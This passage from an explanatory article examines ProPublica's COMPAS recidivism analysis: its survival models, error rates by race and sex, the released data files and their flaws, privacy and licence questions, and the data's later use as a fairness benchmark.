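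Someone who has not re-offended when the records end is "censored": the model uses the time observed, with no assumption about what happened later. A woman screened in October 2014 with no new offence by April 2016 stays in the analysis for up to 18 months. The Cox model therefore avoids the cutoff error that Barenstein found in the two-year files.

Northpointe found that some people in the survival data had overlapping intervals, which made the model count some days twice. ProPublica conceded that this mistake affected four of the 10,985 people in its violence data but said that removing them would not change the results, which is very likely true with so few cases.

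The survival model estimates hazard ratios, which compare groups by the rate at which members who have not yet re-offended go on to do so. People with high scores re-offended at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores, and people with medium scores at 2.2 times the low-score rate. Northpointe's own validation study, which used the same technique, had reported a hazard ratio of 5.6 for high scores.

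ProPublica also reported concordance, the share of comparable pairs in which the person with the higher score re-offended sooner. It was 63.6 percent using the three bands and 66.4 percent using the ten deciles, which can separate people within the same band. For the violence score it was 65.1 percent. All three figures are well above the 50 percent expected by chance but below the 70 percent that Northpointe used in its study as a rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy. Northpointe had reported 68 percent for its own sample.

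Concordance was almost identical by race, at 62.5 percent for white defendants and 62.3 percent for black defendants. Flores and colleagues found similar results with a related measure, the probability that a randomly chosen re-offender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-re-offender. It was 69 percent for white defendants and 70 percent for black defendants. As with the ROC curves, a score can rank defendants equally well within each group and still have different error rates for the two groups.

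ProPublica used Kaplan-Meier curves to estimate the share of people who had re-offended by each date. At each new offence, the method divides the number of people re-offending by the number still free and under observation, which allows for some people being followed for less time. Among people with high scores, an estimated 61.2 percent of men and 47.5 percent of women had re-offended after two years. Berkeley D-Lab concluded from the curves that women rated high risk re-offended at rates similar to those of men rated medium risk.

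Both kinds of regression indicate that COMPAS overstated women's risk relative to men's in Broward County. In ProPublica's logistic model, women were 19 percent more likely than comparable men to get a higher-risk score, although the gap was smaller and not significant in Rudin and colleagues' replication. In Flores and colleagues' model, women's odds of re-offending were 0.61 times those of men with the same score. That difference was larger than any between black and white defendants with equal scores. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

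### Two readings of the race interaction

ProPublica then added race to the Cox model, with an interaction term to test whether the ratio between the re-offending rates of high and low scorers differed for black and white defendants. White defendants with high scores re-offended at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants with low scores, while the ratio for black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score was "performing differently among racial subgroups."

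Those ratios have different starting points, because black defendants with low scores re-offended faster than white defendants with low scores. Measuring everyone against low-scoring white defendants gives another picture, again calculated from the published coefficients:

| Score | White | Black | Black rate divided by white rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Medium | 2.32 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
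| High | 3.61 | 3.95 | 1.09 |

Black defendants re-offended at a higher rate than white defendants in every score band, as ProPublica noted. Their rate rose less from the low band to the high band because it was already higher in the low band. The model therefore does not support the idea that a high score exaggerated a black defendant's risk compared with a white defendant's, and if anything, a low score understated it.

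The interaction's p-value for high scores was 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Flores and colleagues argued that the threshold should be 0.001 for a sample of more than 10,000. They accused ProPublica of "data torturing", though ProPublica had printed the p-value and described the result as "almost statistically significant". The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from no difference between black and white defendants to a high-to-low ratio about a third smaller for black defendants. For the violence score, ProPublica found no significant interaction.

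## What was released and how others used it

ProPublica posted its data and code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so critics could rerun its regressions. The introduction to the repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, is only a few lines long. It identifies a database called compas.db as the main dataset, describes most of the other files as "Other files as needed for the analysis", and defines none of the columns. Users have had to work out for themselves what each file is for.

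### The files

| File | Contents | Role in ProPublica's analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| compas.db | Database of scores, demographics, criminal history, jail and prison time | Source of the files built to study re-offending |
| Compas Analysis.ipynb | Notebook of code and results | Runs the published calculations |
| compas-scores-raw.csv | 60,843 scores, 28 columns | Scores before ProPublica removed those not made at the pretrial stage |
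| compas-scores.csv | 11,757 people | Everyone with a pretrial score |
| compas-scores-two-years.csv | 7,214 people, 53 columns | Logistic regression for the general score |
| compas-scores-two-years-violent.csv | 4,743 people | Logistic regression for the violence score |
| cox-parsed.csv | 13,419 intervals for 10,331 people | Cox model and error tables for the general score |
| cox-violent-parsed.csv | 18,316 intervals | Cox model and error tables for the violence score |

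The raw file has one row per score, not per person. At three scores per assessment, it covers 20,281 assessments. It has no columns on re-offending, according to the list in Baselight's *COMPAS Recidivism Racial Bias*, which comes from a copy on the data-sharing site Kaggle. The full pretrial file does record re-offending but, as Barenstein notes, lacks the data on prison time needed to determine who was free for two years.

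ProPublica used a Python script to calculate its general error tables from cox-parsed.csv, and Berkeley D-Lab reran that script. Downey (2018) rebuilt the tables from the two-year file in a public notebook and matched every count.

The two-year file is therefore the starting point for checking the published error rates. It also works for new research on two-year re-offending, once the user removes everyone screened after 1 April 2014 to correct the faulty cutoff. The survival files suit questions about how soon people re-offend. Researchers who want to define age, criminal history or re-offending differently need the database, which Rudin and colleagues used for their rebuilt dataset.

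Two columns in the two-year file are easy to confuse. "two_year_recid" marks the 3,251 people who re-offended within two years, while "is_recid" also includes 220 who did so later. Columns beginning with "r_" describe the new offence, so a model that uses them to predict re-offending is given the answer in its inputs.

### From 7,214 rows to 6,172

The notebook filters the two-year file before running the logistic regression. It keeps a row only if:

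- the screening took place within 30 days of the arrest
- ProPublica found a case behind the score
- the charge was not an ordinary traffic offence
- the score is valid

Barenstein's counts imply that the second and fourth conditions remove nobody, because ProPublica had already dropped those people when it built the file. The notebook's text, which Responsibly reprints, mentions only two traffic offences, so the 30-day rule must account for at least 1,040 of the 1,042 removed rows.

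Downey's and Responsibly's figures show how much the filters matter:

| | 7,214 rows | 6,172 rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-offended within two years | 45.1% | 45.5% |
| False positive rate, black | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| False positive rate, white | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| False negative rate, black | 28.0% | 28.5% |
| False negative rate, white | 47.7% | 49.6% |
| Positive predictive value, black | 63.0% | 65.0% |
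| Positive predictive value, white | 59.1% | 59.5% |

The filters remove about 14 percent of both black and white defendants. They remove 18 percent of people with scores of 8 to 10 but only 12 percent of people with low scores, which helps explain why the false positive rates fall. The racial gap in those rates barely changes. The filters do not correct the faulty cutoff date.

### What the release lacks

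The largest gap in the files is the questionnaire answers. The files contain each person's scores, age, sex, race, charges and counts of prior offences, but no answers about work, education, drugs or friends. Nobody can therefore use the files to recalculate a COMPAS score or to check whether staff entered the answers correctly. The Kaggle description reproduced by Baselight is misleading because it describes the data as containing the variables COMPAS used to score defendants.

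ProPublica also did not post a ready-made file for its error tables for violent recidivism, which cover 6,454 people. Northpointe had to rebuild that sample for its critique and could not match it exactly. Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept people in the sample for whom it could find no original case, although it dropped them from its other two-year data.

The posted two-year violent file is a flawed substitute because it leaves out everyone who re-offended without violence. Someone later charged only with burglary, for example, has no new violent offence on record and should count as a non-recidivist when testing the violence score, but this file omits them. The omission makes violence look more common. Of the 4,020 people in ProPublica's violence regression, which used this file, 16 percent had a new violent charge, compared with 11 percent of the 6,454. It probably also makes prediction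 look easier, because non-violent re-offenders are likely to resemble violent ones more closely than people with no new offence do.

### Names, birth dates and terms of use

Each row of the two-year file gives a person's full name and date of birth, along with case numbers, charges and jail dates. The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* reports that nobody notified these people or asked for their consent. The information came from public records, but thousands of people are much easier to search for in a single downloadable table than in separate county records.

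ProPublica had one good reason to include names. It had matched records by name and date of birth, so outsiders needed both to look for wrong matches. But most later users don't need the names. ProPublica's *Data Store Archive*, a list of its past data releases, shows that it published two databases of alleged gang members in 2018 without names.

Errors make the exposure worse. If ProPublica's estimated matching error rate of 3.75 percent applies to the two-year file, about 270 of its 7,214 named people have a wrong match, and some may have another person's arrest listed under their name. Even a correct entry may show a charge that never led to a conviction. If a court later seals a record, existing copies of the file will still contain it.

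Teaching notebooks often display the first few rows of a dataset, which here means publishing people's names and birth dates online. It is safer to calculate each person's age at screening, which also corrects ProPublica's age variable, and then delete the names, birth dates and case numbers before displaying anything. The remaining data is still not anonymous, since someone could use the charges and jail dates to find a person in the county's records.

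The legal terms are unclear. The *Datasheet* reports that the GitHub repository specifies no licence, but ProPublica's data archive lists the same release under its standard terms. ProPublica's *Terms of Use* require publications to cite ProPublica and forbid:

- republishing the raw data in full
- distributing any part of it on a stand-alone basis
- changing it, except to update or correct it
- reselling it or charging people to see it

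Downey complied by linking to the file instead of posting a copy. Many others have posted copies, which appears to break the terms if those terms apply to the GitHub files. Removing the people affected by the faulty cutoff should count as a correction, but the terms seem to bar anyone from publishing the corrected file as a separate dataset. It is also uncertain how far ProPublica could enforce such terms over facts taken from public records.

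### Reanalysis and correction

The release let ProPublica's critics check its work quickly. Northpointe published its reanalysis, including the objections to the regressions, within seven weeks of the original article.

Data scientists also began posting their own analyses, and some misread the columns. On 3 August 2016, Abe Gong (abegong) posted a comparison of the violence score with general re-offending. Three days later, ProPublica's Jeff Larson pointed out that the two-year file has a separate column for the general score. Gong thanked him and reported that the plot "tightens up quite a bit" with the right column. Larson also advised using the two-year violent file to study the violence score. That advice was risky because that file leaves out non-violent re-offenders. ProPublica had not used it for its own violent error tables.

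Downey used the data to calculate the error rates of a score whose low-risk and higher-risk labels were equally reliable for every group. Given the whole sample's predictive values and each group's own base rate, such a score would have a false positive rate of 53 percent for black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. The actual COMPAS rates were 45 and 23 percent, so the gap between the groups was smaller than equally reliable labels would have produced.

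### Dressel and Farid's comparison with untrained people

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (January 2018), used the two-year file to compare COMPAS's predictions with those of people with no expertise. Dressel and Farid took 1,000 of the 7,214 defendants and wrote a short description of each, giving sex, age, current charge and criminal history but not race. They recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 descriptions, and asked whether each defendant would re-offend within two years.

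Individual participants were right 62 percent of the time on average. Taking the majority vote of the 20 answers about each defendant raised accuracy to 67 percent, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS on the same defendants. The majority votes had false positive rates of 37 percent for black defendants and 27 percent for white defendants, compared with 40 and 25 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid then built a simple statistical model using only age and number of prior convictions, which was also right 67 percent of the time.

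In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the study had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. It said there are six, and that most of the questionnaire measures a person's needs, such as help with drugs or work. This also corrects the impression left by ProPublica's article that all 137 questions are used to calculate the risk score. An input can combine several answers, so the six may draw on many more than six questions. The correction does little to weaken the study's main result, though it is less surprising that two facts about a person can match a formula with six inputs than one with 137.

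equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their two-factor model on the same people, which would exaggerate its accuracy. In fact, they had repeatedly trained the model on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the other 20 percent. equivant was right that they had no outside sample, so the result might not hold in another county. The company also took the similar accuracy as a point in COMPAS's favour. It does support the claim that COMPAS has some predictive power, but it gives a county little reason to buy the tool if a rule based on age and prior convictions performs as well.

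The study also used the data with the faulty cutoff, which makes accuracy of 65 to 67 percent look more impressive than it is. In Barenstein's corrected sample, COMPAS is only about two percentage points more accurate than a rule that predicts nobody will re-offend.

### Copies in toolkits and classrooms

Software packages distribute several different versions of the released data under the name COMPAS. The Responsibly package applies the notebook's filters automatically and supplies 6,172 rows. Its default outcome is "is_recid", so users who don't change it are not studying two-year re-offending. The *Modified COMPAS dataset* in the R package fairmodels has the same number of rows but only seven variables. It leaves out the COMPAS score, so researchers can use it to train a new predictor but not to audit COMPAS.

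Fairness Measures' *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination* offers a dataset with 60,843 rows and 28 columns, the same dimensions as the raw score file, and suggests using it for classification. The raw score file does not record who re-offended, so users would have to predict something else, such as the score itself.

Documentation varies as much as the data. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, a port called *compas-recividivsm* has a blank licence field but carries a warning of "serious known social impacts and biases". A separate upload, *Compas*, includes the two-year violent file, and its description is "The Compas dataset is cool." In the catalogue of TIB, a German science library, the entry *COMPAS recidivism prediction dataset* (2025) links to ProPublica's repository but wrongly lists Isabel Valera, Adish Singla and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez,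 who used the data in a 2018 paper, as its authors.

University courses use the data to teach competing definitions of fairness. *Fairness Week 2*, a 2025 notebook from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, uses the 6,172 filtered cases and reminds students that they concern real people. In the University of Toronto's *Mini-Project 2* (2026), students download the two-year file from GitHub and apply ProPublica's filters "exactly". Neither set of filters removes the 2014 screenings that inflate the re-offending rate, a problem Barenstein described in 2019. The *Datasheet* reports that ProPublica has not updated the repository since 2017, so the file still contains the error.

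The lack of column definitions also causes trouble in teaching. In a 2019 homework sheet, a Carnegie Mellon University instructor could not tell whether the count of prior offences meant arrests or convictions. The sheet also described the violent outcome as a subsequent conviction, but ProPublica had counted charges.

### COMPAS as a benchmark for fairness methods

Researchers who design fairer prediction methods need shared datasets, or benchmarks, to compare them. Chouldechova was already using ProPublica's file, restricted to black and white defendants, in October 2016. By 2019 Barenstein thought it was "perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field of algorithmic fairness", but gave no count. It is still in use, and the 2026 paper *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, for example, tested its method on the uncorrected file.

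The release is appealing because it links a real commercial score to later arrests, and such data was scarce. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed American risk tools, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of studies on whether they were racially biased, and that "the data do not exist."

Five years later, Desmarais and seven co-authors published the best-known criticism of how researchers use the data. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that pretrial risk assessment datasets are poorly suited to benchmarking. The datasets contain measurement errors and biases, and police and courts use their discretion differently for different groups. A method that looks fairer on such data may not make anyone's treatment fairer, particularly if its designers know little about how courts use the scores.

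This criticism is strongest when researchers treat re-arrest as if it were the same as re-offending. A method can equalise false positive rates in ProPublica's file and still treat groups unequally if police detect their offences at different rates. The score may also have affected the outcomes used to judge it. Barenstein cites work by the economist Bo Cowgill, who found that judges sometimes use COMPAS scores in bail decisions and that longer detention affects whether people later re-offend.

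The faulty cutoff can also distort benchmarks, because everyone in the two-year file screened after 1 April 2014 re-offended. A model that receives dates can learn to predict re-offending for those 998 people from the dates alone. The version of the data in the R package fairml keeps jail dates in their original order and uses them as predictors, according to the R Project's documentation. A method tested with such dates could score well because of ProPublica's mistake, unless the researcher removes the late screenings first.
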